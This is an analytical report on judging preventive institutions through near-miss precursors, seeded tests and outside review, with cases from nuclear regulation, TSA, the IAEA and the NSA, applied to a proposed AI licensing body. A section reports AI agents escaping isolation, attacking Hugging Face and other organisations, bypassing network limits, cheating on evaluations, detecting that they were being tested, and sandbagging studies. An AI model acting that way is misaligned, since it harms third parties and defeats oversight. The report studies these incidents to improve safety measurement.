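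That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. There were only 74 precursors in the decade, or about seven a year. A rough calculation suggests that the rate would have had to double over the ten years for the test to have an even chance of detecting the increase. The test also found no significant trend in precursors from failed diesel generators, even though there were 16 in the last three years, which ties the highest number in the programme's history. A flat rate could also result from careful operators and better equipment under a mediocre regulator. The licensing body would face the same objection if it cited a flat number of AI incidents.

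### Adding the probabilities together

Counting gives a precursor with a probability of 10⁻⁶ the same weight as one with a probability of 10⁻³. An alternative is to add up the probabilities. The rows below show two invented years. The first has six precursors at 10⁻⁵, one at 10⁻⁴ and one at 10⁻³, and the second has twelve at 10⁻⁵.

| | Number of precursors | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | 1.16 × 10⁻³ |
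| Second year | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The count rises by half while the sum falls by about 90%. One event supplies 86% of the first year's sum, so the result depends mostly on how well analysts understood that event. If its true probability were a third of their estimate, the first year's sum would fall to 4.9 × 10⁻⁴.

NRC publishes a similar figure each year, dividing the sum by the reactors' combined years of operation. NRC (2026) assessed 95 reactors for 2025. With that many reactors, the first year's figure would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor. Real results are as lopsided as the example. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk, and Davis-Besse accounts for about 24% of the total from 1999 to 2018.

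Such a sum can overstate the yearly risk of a meltdown because the same accident can enter it more than once. Suppose an accident requires a valve and a pump to fail in the same year, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. The true risk is one in 10,000 a year. When only the valve fails, the analyst records a 1% chance that the pump would have failed too, and does the reverse when only the pump fails. Each of these near misses happens about once a century, so the recorded probabilities average two in 10,000 a year, twice the true risk.

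The sum can also be too low, since it leaves out whatever analysts can't model. In 1990 they identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information. In 2024 most of the NRC's plant models did not cover fires or floods inside the plant, though analysts try to allow for them separately. The sum also omits any kind of accident that nobody has put on a tree.

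Another problem is that faults can go undetected for years. Of the 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 that involved a fault without an emergency, 23 had existed for at least ten years, and nine of those dated from the plant's construction. When such a fault is found, NRC adds its risk to every full year in which the fault existed. A year that looked safe when it ended can therefore look worse a decade later. If the licensing body published a yearly sum, it would have to treat the figures for recent years as provisional.

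Comparing distant years is even harder. The first study estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor per year for 1969 to 1979, and the next estimated 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980 and 1981, about 14 times lower. Some of that fall was real, because plants had become more reliable and added protective features. But NRC has since changed its models and screening rules many times, and such changes can alter the sum even if the plants stay the same. Sattison warns against drawing overall risk trends from NRC's reports. More recent changes added earthquakes to NRC's analysis of every fault in 2018 and high winds in 2020.

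Estimates for individual events are more useful than the total. They show which events came closest to an accident and which barriers failed most often, so engineers know what to fix first. The licensing body could use near misses in the same way long before it could credibly estimate the risk of catastrophe from them.

### AI agents that reached real systems

AI agents carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In 2026, several reached real systems they were not authorised to enter.

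In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

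Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The list should also include the access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

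| Incident | What failed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Isolation of the agents, and OpenAI's early detection | The agents' narrow aim; OpenAI's containment after 20 July |
| Three organisations | The set-up of the tests, and the organisations' defences | Not clear from the press account |
| Outside chatbot | The network restriction | OpenAI stopped the training run |
| Medicare portal | Protection of non-public files | The agent reached no sensitive personal data |

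The incidents fit the definition of a precursor because some barriers failed and no catastrophe followed. The barrier that held most clearly was the developer's ability to stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, though in the Hugging Face case the developer stopped them only after the attack had ended. The agents' narrow aim also limited the harm, but it doesn't count as a barrier. If 700 agents had been trying to do as much damage as possible, other defences might have stopped them, but this attack did not test those defences.

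### What an AI precursor programme would lack

NRC could estimate how close Davis-Besse came to core damage because it had a model of the plant. Nobody has a validated event tree that leads from an AI agent's unauthorised access to a catastrophe. One analyst might put the chance that the Hugging Face attack would turn into a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, and neither could prove the other wrong. Under NRC's thresholds, the attack would be a significant precursor by the first estimate and not a precursor at all by the second.

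Barriers against AI agents may also fail together. Suppose three barriers each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three will fail in 0.1% of attempts. But the skill that lets an agent escape its isolation might also help it avoid monitoring and break through the target's defences. If the other two barriers each had a 50% chance of failing after the first failed, all three would fail in 2.5% of attempts, 25 times as often. Nuclear engineers also face shared causes of failure, but they can estimate them from decades of equipment records.

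Sattison lists mature risk assessment among the requirements for a precursor programme, and AI clearly doesn't have it. But the nuclear programme didn't fully meet that requirement at first either. It began with generic event trees for the two American reactor types and only four kinds of initial disturbance. Plants had kept filing reports, so later analysts could go back to old events with better models. They finished analysing the events of 1982 and 1983 only in 1997. An AI programme could likewise start by recording what happened in detail, including which barriers failed and which held, and estimate probabilities once someone has a good enough model.

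It would also need exposure data, which measures how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. The NRC divides incident counts by years of reactor operation. For AI agents, the equivalent might be hours of operation, or the number of tasks they attempt with internet access. Suppose incidents rise from 4 to 12 in a year while the agents' total working hours grow tenfold. The rate per hour has fallen by 70%, which suggests that safeguards improved, but the number of chances for a catastrophe may still have tripled. An institution that published only the count or only the rate could choose whichever made it look better.

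The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This is a rare case where the total number of runs is known. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. There is no simple way to convert this result into a rate for ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards differ.

Near-miss counts depend heavily on the model and the test conditions. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on the institute's test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures can show whether one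 model oversteps more than another under the same conditions, but not how often the public version does so with its filters on.

AI incidents also lack common definitions. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a shared vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so they don't have to argue about terms in a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify. A cyberattack might spread to a laboratory's biological safety systems, or a model might copy part of itself elsewhere and then do nothing more. One company could record the second case as a loss of control and another as a minor security fault.

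Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans for responding to each one. The registry is meant to help them coordinate in a crisis, but the scenarios could also serve as the first rough branches of an event tree. Analysts could then record how far each real incident had progressed along a scenario, even without knowing the probability of the next step.

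### What developers have to report

Existing laws mostly require developers to report harm, which is a different thing from a near miss. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

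- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these clearly covers near misses. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face attack, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this revealed enough catastrophic risk. California will publish the reports from 2027, but only as anonymised totals.

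The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their results, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. That could cover cases like Hugging Face, but an agent that escaped its isolation and affected nothing important would probably not be counted.

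New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian model but gives developers 72 hours to report. None of the three laws requires developers to report the hours of operation or number of attempts needed to turn a count into a rate. A developer might also have to report an event to the EU but not to California, so the combined total would have no clear meaning.

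These laws will produce some valuable accounts of serious events. To provide precursor data as well, they would have to require a report whenever a safety function fails, even if no harm follows, as the nuclear rule does. The licensing body could write such a duty into its licences. Each time an AI system got past a barrier meant to contain it, the developer would report the failure, which other barriers held, who noticed, and how long it took them to notice. The developer would also report how much its agents had been used, including in months without incidents.

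Companies outside the licensing system would have no duty to report near misses, so the body could build a good record of near misses among licensed developers and know almost nothing about programmes in the states it excludes. A fall in reports from licensed companies would not be evidence against the objection that exclusion drives states to build their own systems.

### When the count goes up

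A new reporting duty almost always produces more reports, whether or not the world has become more dangerous. Suppose 100 incidents happen in the first year and developers report 30% of them. By the third year only 60 happen, but developers have learned to notice them and report 80%. The number of reports rises from 30 to 48 while the number of incidents falls by 40%. Reports can also fall without a drop in incidents if companies fear losing their licences and stop reporting. Sattison names fear of repercussions and the protection of company secrets as obstacles that a precursor programme has to address.

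A second source of reports can help separate the two explanations. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, and the cloud companies that rent them computers independently detect 30, of which 20 also appear in the developers' reports. The developers have reported two thirds of the incidents that the cloud companies found. If that share holds generally, about 60 incidents happened. The method fails if both groups tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely when an agent hides its actions well. Still, a body that repeated the calculation each year could tell whether reporting had changed. A second source is useful even when the law is strict: NRC found the tenth precursor of 2024 through an inspection, not an event report.

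Even if the count is accurate, supporters of a regulator can take a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked, and critics can take it as proof that they are failing. Both can be right about different safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, isolation failed and containment eventually worked, so the incident should lower confidence in isolation and slightly raise confidence in containment.

A near miss is also evidence about the danger itself. In the earlier illustration, ten years without a catastrophe left the observer 39% sure that the danger was serious and 59% sure that the body was effective. Suppose a grave near miss occurred during that decade, and that the chance of one was 90% with a serious danger and a useless body, 60% with a serious danger and an effective body, and 5% with a slight danger. The observer would then be 90% sure that the danger was serious, but only 62% sure that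 the body was effective. Near misses can therefore counter the preparedness paradox without showing that the institution deserves credit.

A near miss is more serious when fewer barriers were left to stop it. If ten incidents got past the first of four barriers and the second stopped them all, the institution still had two barriers in reserve. If only the fourth barrier stopped them, its perfect record would still be a reason for alarm, because ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% per incident, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. The institution could state in its published criteria that any incident stopped only by the last barrier will count against the institution, however well that barrier performed.

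## Testing whether the institution would catch a violation

An institution can learn how well its barriers hold without waiting for a near miss by running seeded tests, in which testers plant violations and see whether inspectors catch them. A few tests can show a lot because the testers know what violations there are to find, which nobody knows after a quiet year. Catching ten planted violations out of ten is about 600 times as likely for inspectors who catch 95% of violations as for inspectors who catch half.

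The share of planted violations that inspectors catch is an interim indicator, something that can be measured now and should track the risk of a catastrophe later. Institutions more often publish indicators that are less closely related to that risk.

### From budgets to response times

The table starts with the indicator furthest from the outcome and ends with the closest.

| Indicator | What it shows | How someone could game it |
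|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as money and staff | The institution could do the work | Spend more on whatever looks like safety |
| Inspections done | Inspectors are busy | Make many short visits to easy sites |
| Compliance found | Inspectors found few violations where they looked | Look less hard, or only where nothing is likely to be wrong |
| Share of planted violations detected | Inspectors can find violations like the planted ones | Plant easy ones, or let the inspectors know |
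| Time from detection to action | The institution acts on what it finds | Start the clock late, count a letter as action, or leave out open cases |

Spending a lot on security can bring little improvement. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and bags at US airports, spent $540 million on checked-baggage equipment and $11 million on training after a 2009 review. A later government review found no noticeable improvement, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015).

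Counts of inspections are a little better, since inspectors can't find anything at a site they never visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). But the count would be the same if the inspectors had missed every violation.

A compliance rate can even make the worse inspectorate look better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies break the rules. Inspectors who catch 20% of violators will report 98% compliance, and inspectors who catch 90% will report 91%. A seeded test measures the share of violators that inspectors catch. If the first inspectorate knew that its share was 20%, it could work out from the 20 violators it caught that there were probably about 100 in total.

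An institution's response time depends on whether it is measured from the first alert or from the start of the violation. On the morning of 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received an alert about data leaving a system on which they were testing AI agents, and they stopped all the test runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) also states that the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before staff stopped the runs. AISI could have made itself look better by reporting only the one-hour response, but it published both dates and admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

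### What 60 catches out of 60 can prove

The exact formula behind the rule of three also applies to missed violations. If inspectors catch all of n planted violations, and the tests are independent, the 95% lower confidence bound on their detection rate is 0.05^(1/n). If they catch 60 out of 60, the bound is about 95%.

| Planted violations caught | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
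| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 57 of 60 | 88% |
| 59 of 60 | 92% |
| 60 of 60 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

The bound applies only to violations like the planted ones. Suppose the 60 tests consisted of 50 false declarations and 10 hidden computing clusters. If inspectors caught them all, the lower bound would be 94% for false declarations but only 74% for clusters, and the tests would provide no evidence about a third kind of violation. A real violator will prefer whatever the inspectors are worst at finding, so the institution should publish a separate result for each kind and let outsiders judge the institution by the lowest one.

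An inspector who flags every case would also catch 60 out of 60, so testers have to include clean cases and count the false alarms. Suppose the licensing body receives 1,000 declarations a year, of which 10 are false. If its inspectors catch all 10 but also flag 10% of the honest ones, they will raise 109 alarms, and 99 will be mistaken. The body might then miss its 30-day limit for decisions, or its staff might start ignoring alarms.

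### Fake bombs at airport checkpoints

By the spring of 2015, the United States had gone more than 13 years without another attack like those of September 2001. Undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security then reportedly got mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Fishel and colleagues got the figure from officials briefed on the findings, and government officials confirmed it to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). In one test, a tester set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

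Seventy tests were enough to expose the problem. If they were a fair sample, the 95% upper bound on the detection rate was about 11%. Showing that an inspectorate is very good takes many more tests than showing it is bad.

The 2015 testers got through almost every time, and it is hard to blame that on the difficulty of the tests. In 2013, John Pistole, then head of TSA, had described an earlier group of testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screeners' procedures were. But Zenko reports in *How Not to Red Team* that the department's inspector general told Congress that the 2015 testers had no specialised background or training.

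The checkpoints had a detection rate of 4% in the test, so they can't have produced the years of calm by catching most bombs. Perhaps few people tried to bring one, other layers of security stopped them earlier, or the sight of a checkpoint deterred them. The low detection rate also doesn't mean that an attack was likely, because it doesn't measure how many people were trying.

Congress's auditors at GAO later found that TSA's own covert tests could overstate how well screeners performed. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared tests by headquarters staff with tests by airport staff using the same scenarios. It covered about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, the airport staff recorded higher detection rates, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable results.

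The auditors saw some likely reasons for the higher local figures. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them, which could have alerted screeners. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Such clues could have raised the figures without anyone meaning to cheat. But TSA was reporting the local figures every quarter to the White House's Office of Management and Budget as a measure of performance.

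A second office within TSA had better methods, which a licensing body could copy:

- It chose airports at random, so that its results could describe the whole country.
- It told the local director only just before a test, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after one round, because word spreads quickly.
- It decided before testing began which results it would discard, so that nobody could drop the embarrassing ones afterwards.
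- It gave a confidence interval with each detection rate.

TSA also began to assess its regional and airport managers partly on how closely local test results matched those of the headquarters testers. Managers gain nothing by making the local tests easier, because that would widen the gap between the two sets of results.

GAO reports that the second office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to TSA's process for fixing them since 2015, and that TSA had formally resolved none of them through that process by September 2018. In some cases, TSA took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. An institution should report how long its open cases have been waiting as well as its average resolution time, because the average can't be calculated when no cases have been resolved.

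The government classified the detection rates, so the public can't use GAO's report to tell whether screening improved. Some secrecy is justified because a list of current weaknesses would help attackers. The licensing body could publish its overall detection rates on a fixed date each year and keep the details of a failure private until it had fixed the problem. If it could decide each year whether to publish, it would be tempted to release only the good results.

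### Iraq's undeclared sites

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked the nuclear material that states declared. Its regular inspections in Iraq found the declared material in order while the country ran an undeclared weapons programme. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council resolution 687 made the agency responsible for verifying that the programme was dismantled. Mayhew (2023) writes that these inspections revealed significant undeclared nuclear activities. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, the agency found nuclear activities at thirty sites, only one of which Iraq had declared as containing nuclear material. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a Stanford paper, notes that people had suspected the Iraqi effort but "grossly underestimated" it.

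Seeded tests would not have helped if the testers had shared the inspectors' assumption about where to look. If they had planted 60 errors in the records of the declared site in 1989, and the inspectors had caught every one, the lower bound of 95% on the detection rate would have been valid only for errors in those records, not for the other 29 sites.

In a training series by PNNL, a US national laboratory, a participant in the reforms recalls that Iraq showed that the agency needed to check for undeclared work even at places it already knew about.

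The agency's governing bodies then reaffirmed that it had to look for undeclared material as well, and at the end of 1993 its staff began a reform programme. The first part used legal powers the agency already had. The second produced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. The protocol covers the state's entire nuclear fuel cycle, including activities that don't involve nuclear material.

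The agency now publishes stronger conclusions about states where it can see more. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. According to IAEA figures, 137 of these also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. It gave its strongest assurance for about 41% of the states with comprehensive agreements.

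The IAEA also discloses where it can verify very little. Some states with little or no nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that doesn't require an initial report on their material and suspends the agency's right to verify it. The IAEA warns that its ability to draw a credible conclusion about these states is "significantly affected". The licensing body could likewise publish a country-by-country list of what it can and can't inspect, which would be less misleading than a single compliance rate. But even the IAEA's strongest conclusion is a judgement about a state and doesn't give the probability that inspectors would have found a hidden programme.

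States could still hide nuclear programmes after the reforms. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the agency confirmed in 2003 that Iran had secretly developed the basis for enriching uranium on an industrial scale. The agency then determined that an Iranian "policy of concealment" had deceived it for twenty years. About half of those years came after Iraq's programme was discovered. Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lacked their most important new powers there. IAEA (2025) reported that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations.

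This is a serious warning for a body that excludes most states. The IAEA's better methods work best in states that have agreed to them, and an excluded state has little reason to admit the licensing body's inspectors.

### North Korea's announced tests

A detection system that works from a distance doesn't need the violator's permission. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a global network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. When North Korea announced and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, the network was only about 60% complete, according to the Arms Control Association. Even so, 22 seismic stations detected the explosion, as did a station in northern Canada that samples the air for radioactive material. The CTBTO sent its member states a first automatic analysis in less than two hours and a detailed one two days later.

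North Korea had in effect given the network a free, full-scale seeded test. Taken alone, one detection in one attempt gives a lower bound of only 5% on the detection rate. Physics makes the evidence much stronger, because sensors that detect a magnitude 4.1 explosion should also detect a larger one at the same place. AI inspectors have no such law to rely on, so they might find a large undeclared cluster in one country and miss a larger one in another.

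The 2006 test was still easier to detect than the case that matters most, a state trying to hide a smaller explosion. North Korea wanted the world to know about its test, and CTBTO analysts sped up their work because so many governments were interested. A state hiding a smaller test would give them no announcement and a weaker signal.

The sensors also can't answer every question by themselves. More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of North Korea's test in September 2017, and the signals were consistent with a man-made explosion. But CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) explains that the organisation can classify an explosion as nuclear only after it detects radioactivity in the air. The licensing body would have a similar problem if it found a large computing cluster, which might be training a frontier model or doing something ordinary.

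None of this stopped North Korea from testing nuclear weapons. Its 2017 explosion had a magnitude of 6.1, compared with 4.1 in 2006. The network detected the tests, but responding to them was up to governments.

### From detection to lower risk

A seeded test covers one link in a chain. The share of dangerous projects that the licensing body stops depends on three things:

share stopped = share within reach × share detected × share halted in time

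Suppose companies and governments start 100 dangerous projects, 70 of them in places the body can inspect. The body detects 95% of those 70, and it halts 80% of the detected projects before they do harm. It will stop about 53 of the 100. Of the other 47, 30 are in places it can't inspect, about 13 are detected but not halted in time, and only 3 or 4 escape detection. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the number stopped to 56, while enabling the body to inspect 90 of the projects instead would increase it to 68.

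Testers can also test the response by letting some planted violations run until the board has to decide what to do. Inspectors might find a false declaration in a day and then wait two months for the board to suspend the licence, which would be too late to stop a six-week training run. Testers should therefore record the time from the start of the violation until the violator can no longer continue it.

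Deterrence is harder to test. Suppose a company expects to gain $100 million from an unlicensed run and would pay a $400 million penalty if the body caught and punished it. The run stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 25%, so even a far from perfect inspectorate could deter it. But a tester who plants a violation isn't afraid of the penalty, so the test can't show how many companies the penalty would deter. Deterrence also depends on what companies believe about their chance of being caught, so publishing a detection rate of 95% may discourage violations, while publishing a rate of 10% may encourage them.

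If deterrence works very well, inspectors will find almost no real violations, and their record will look just like that of inspectors who miss everything. Seeded tests can distinguish the two, because competent inspectors will catch the planted cases even when there are no real violations to find. Regular tests also keep inspectors in practice when real cases are rare.

Testing the inspectors can't show anything about projects outside the body's reach, and strict inspection could push more projects there. If 10 of the 70 projects within reach moved to excluded states, the body would stop about 46 projects instead of 53, even though its detection rate would still be 95%.

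### What AI safety institutes publish about themselves

The existing AI safety institutes mostly do testing and research. Britain's AISI issues no licences, and a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), describes its testing as a voluntary collaboration with developers. It would therefore be unfair to expect AISI to report a compliance rate, but it could still measure how often its evaluations would miss a dangerous model.

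Most of what AISI reports about itself falls under resources and inspections. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists ten achievements, including tests of more than 30 advanced models, new software tools and partnerships with developers. It also mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities that an exercise with the company Grey Swan identified in AI agents. That result is useful, but a reader can't turn it into a detection rate without knowing how many vulnerabilities there were to find. The review doesn't give a detection rate for the institute's own evaluations either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the abilities of AI systems, some of which AISI found to be doubling every eight months. This is evidence about the danger, and it would be the same however well or badly the institute was reducing it.

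AISI's closest approach to a seeded test of its own work was an experiment on "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One AISI team prepared a mixture of sandbagging models and harmless decoys, and another tried to tell them apart. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the second team could not do so reliably, and that the more promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get. The planted models were only a stand-in for real deception, which may be easier or harder to spot. Still, publishing a result like this gives outsiders a much better reason to trust an institute's other results than another count of models tested would.

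AISI's *Blog* lists other findings that affect how far its evaluations can be trusted. In April 2026, an AI agent running in the institute's closed test environment worked out the name of the organisation despite initial countermeasures, much as the airport screeners recognised the testers' bag. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a high score may not always reflect the skill the test was meant to measure.

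The July incident provides only one case of the time from detection to action, so it can't show how quickly AISI usually responds. In October, AISI published posts on the incident's causes, the security changes it had made, and the work that remained. That is more follow-up than GAO found for TSA's nine vulnerabilities.

The institutes' international network has concentrated on methods. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which covers how to choose what to measure, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. In July 2025, participants ran their third joint testing exercise, which AISI says aimed to refine their methods for testing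 AI agents.

Common methods make it easier to compare institutes, but all ten could follow the same guidance and miss the same hazard. The network could test for this by sending each member the same set of models, some with a planted hazard, and publishing how many of the hazards each one found. If they all missed the same hazards, the network would learn that a second opinion from another member adds little.

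### Seeded tests for a licensing body

A licensing body could start by testing whether it catches false declarations, since these are easy to plant. A cooperating developer would file a declaration with an error the testers chose, such as understating the size of a training run. The body could run 60 of these tests in a year, enough to estimate its detection rate fairly precisely.

The body could also test whether inspectors find undeclared computing clusters. A government and a cloud company would agree to leave a real cluster out of their declarations, and the testers would record how long the inspectors took to notice it. These tests would be expensive, so the body might manage only five a year. Catching five out of five gives a lower bound of 55% on the detection rate, and four years of perfect results would raise it to 86% if the inspectors' methods and the clusters stayed similar. The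 results would apply mainly to countries that cooperate with the body. To learn about the others, it would need an excluded state to volunteer as a host.

In the third test, a trusted laboratory would give some models a harmless substitute for a dangerous ability, such as detailed knowledge of an invented topic that the evaluators had agreed to treat as forbidden. It would submit them for evaluation along with ordinary models, and the correct decision would be to refuse a licence to the models with the substitute. Inventing the topic avoids creating a real danger, but it also makes the test less realistic. Good results would show that evaluators can find hidden knowledge of that kind, but would be weaker evidence that they can find a model's ability to escape human control.

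All three tests need protection against accidents and abuse. Before each test, the testers should give a sealed description of it to someone outside the inspectorate. A company caught in a real violation then couldn't pretend it had been taking part in a test, and officials couldn't decide afterwards that a test they had failed was only practice. A few people must also be able to stop a test before the body punishes anyone or accuses a government of hiding a cluster. The inspectors' managers should not run the tests, since they would have the same reasons as the airport staff to make the tests easy.

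The body could also make the claim it publishes in advance depend on the results of these tests. For example, it could promise to withdraw the claim if its inspectors missed more than 10% of the planted violations of any kind. For false declarations, 60 tests a year would be enough to apply this rule annually. With only five hidden clusters a year, a single miss would exceed the limit, and inspectors who catch 95% of clusters would still miss at least one in about 23% of years. The body would do better to judge the cluster results over several years, and to set the number of years before the first one begins.

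## Having outsiders check the institution's claims

Officials who defend a preventive programme usually cite the disasters it averted rather than its detection rate. Outsiders struggle to check these claims because the evidence is often secret and the disaster never happened. However, outsiders thoroughly reviewed one large set of such claims in the United States in 2013 and 2014.

### Fifty-four disrupted plots

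In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Later that month its director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA's surveillance programmes had prevented more than 50 terrorist plots since 2001 (Simeone, 2013, *NSA Chief*). President Barack Obama said at least 50 threats had been averted.

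In a chart it declassified in July, the NSA made a weaker claim, that the programmes had contributed to the government's understanding of terrorism on 54 occasions and "in many cases" had enabled it to disrupt potential attacks. ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) points out that this is very different from thwarting 54 attacks, and that Alexander described only 42 of the 54 as plots. He told the Senate that 13 of the 54 were in the United States. WNYC Studios' *Not All Plots, Not All Thwarted* contrasts this with Congressman James Lankford's claim that the programme had interrupted 54 plots in the United States.

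The total also combined two programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of who had called whom, when and for how long. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it collected the emails and phone calls of particular foreigners abroad. Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the telephone records, but the single total made it look as if those records had helped in all of them.

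The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five members, examined the programmes separately and had access to classified files. Its chairman, David Medine, told Congress that in its first review the board had found no case in which the telephone records concretely changed the outcome of an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*).

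The board sorted the 12 cases by what the records had contributed, and put some cases in more than one group. In seven, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, nearly always details that the FBI had obtained independently. In five, they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In four, the NSA passed on phone numbers quickly during an urgent investigation, but this didn't help stop an attack. The records arguably led to an unknown suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but wasn't planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already linked to open investigations.

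PCLOB judged the Section 702 programme much more favourably. The board counted about 30 cases in which the programme provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it supported an existing investigation. Together, these cases led to well over 100 arrests.

The success stories of both programmes include the same plot. In September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him urgently for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who was planning with several others to bomb the New York subway within the week. The board concluded that the plot might have succeeded without this tip from the Section 702 programme. The telephone records contributed only a phone number for a conspirator the FBI already knew about.

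*From Input to Impact* (Romaniuk and Chowdhury Fink, 2012) distinguishes governments that evaluate each preventive programme by itself from those that look across several agencies. An evaluator needs both approaches for the subway plot, separating the programmes to see that the telephone records added little and looking at them together to avoid counting the plot twice.

The telephone programme gave no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Some officials told the board that the programme was like a burglar alarm, worth keeping even if no burglar had come yet, but these plots were the kind of threat it was meant to detect. An institution that justifies itself as a warning system should list the threats it ought to have warned about.

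### Four questions about a claimed success

The board's cases suggest four questions to ask about any disaster that an institution says it averted.

- **Was the threat real?** One of the government's success stories was a plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. The men involved did support al-Qaeda, but PCLOB describes an early-stage plot that they had already abandoned.
- **Was it capable?** Zazi's group was. Investigators found bomb components in New York.
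- **Would another barrier have stopped it?** Officials argued that the telephone records could have exposed a hijacker before the attacks of September 2001, because he phoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA already knew the Yemen number, so the government could have asked American phone companies who had called it.
- **Was it only delayed?** Zazi and one accomplice pleaded guilty, and another accomplice received a life sentence, so that group could not simply try again.

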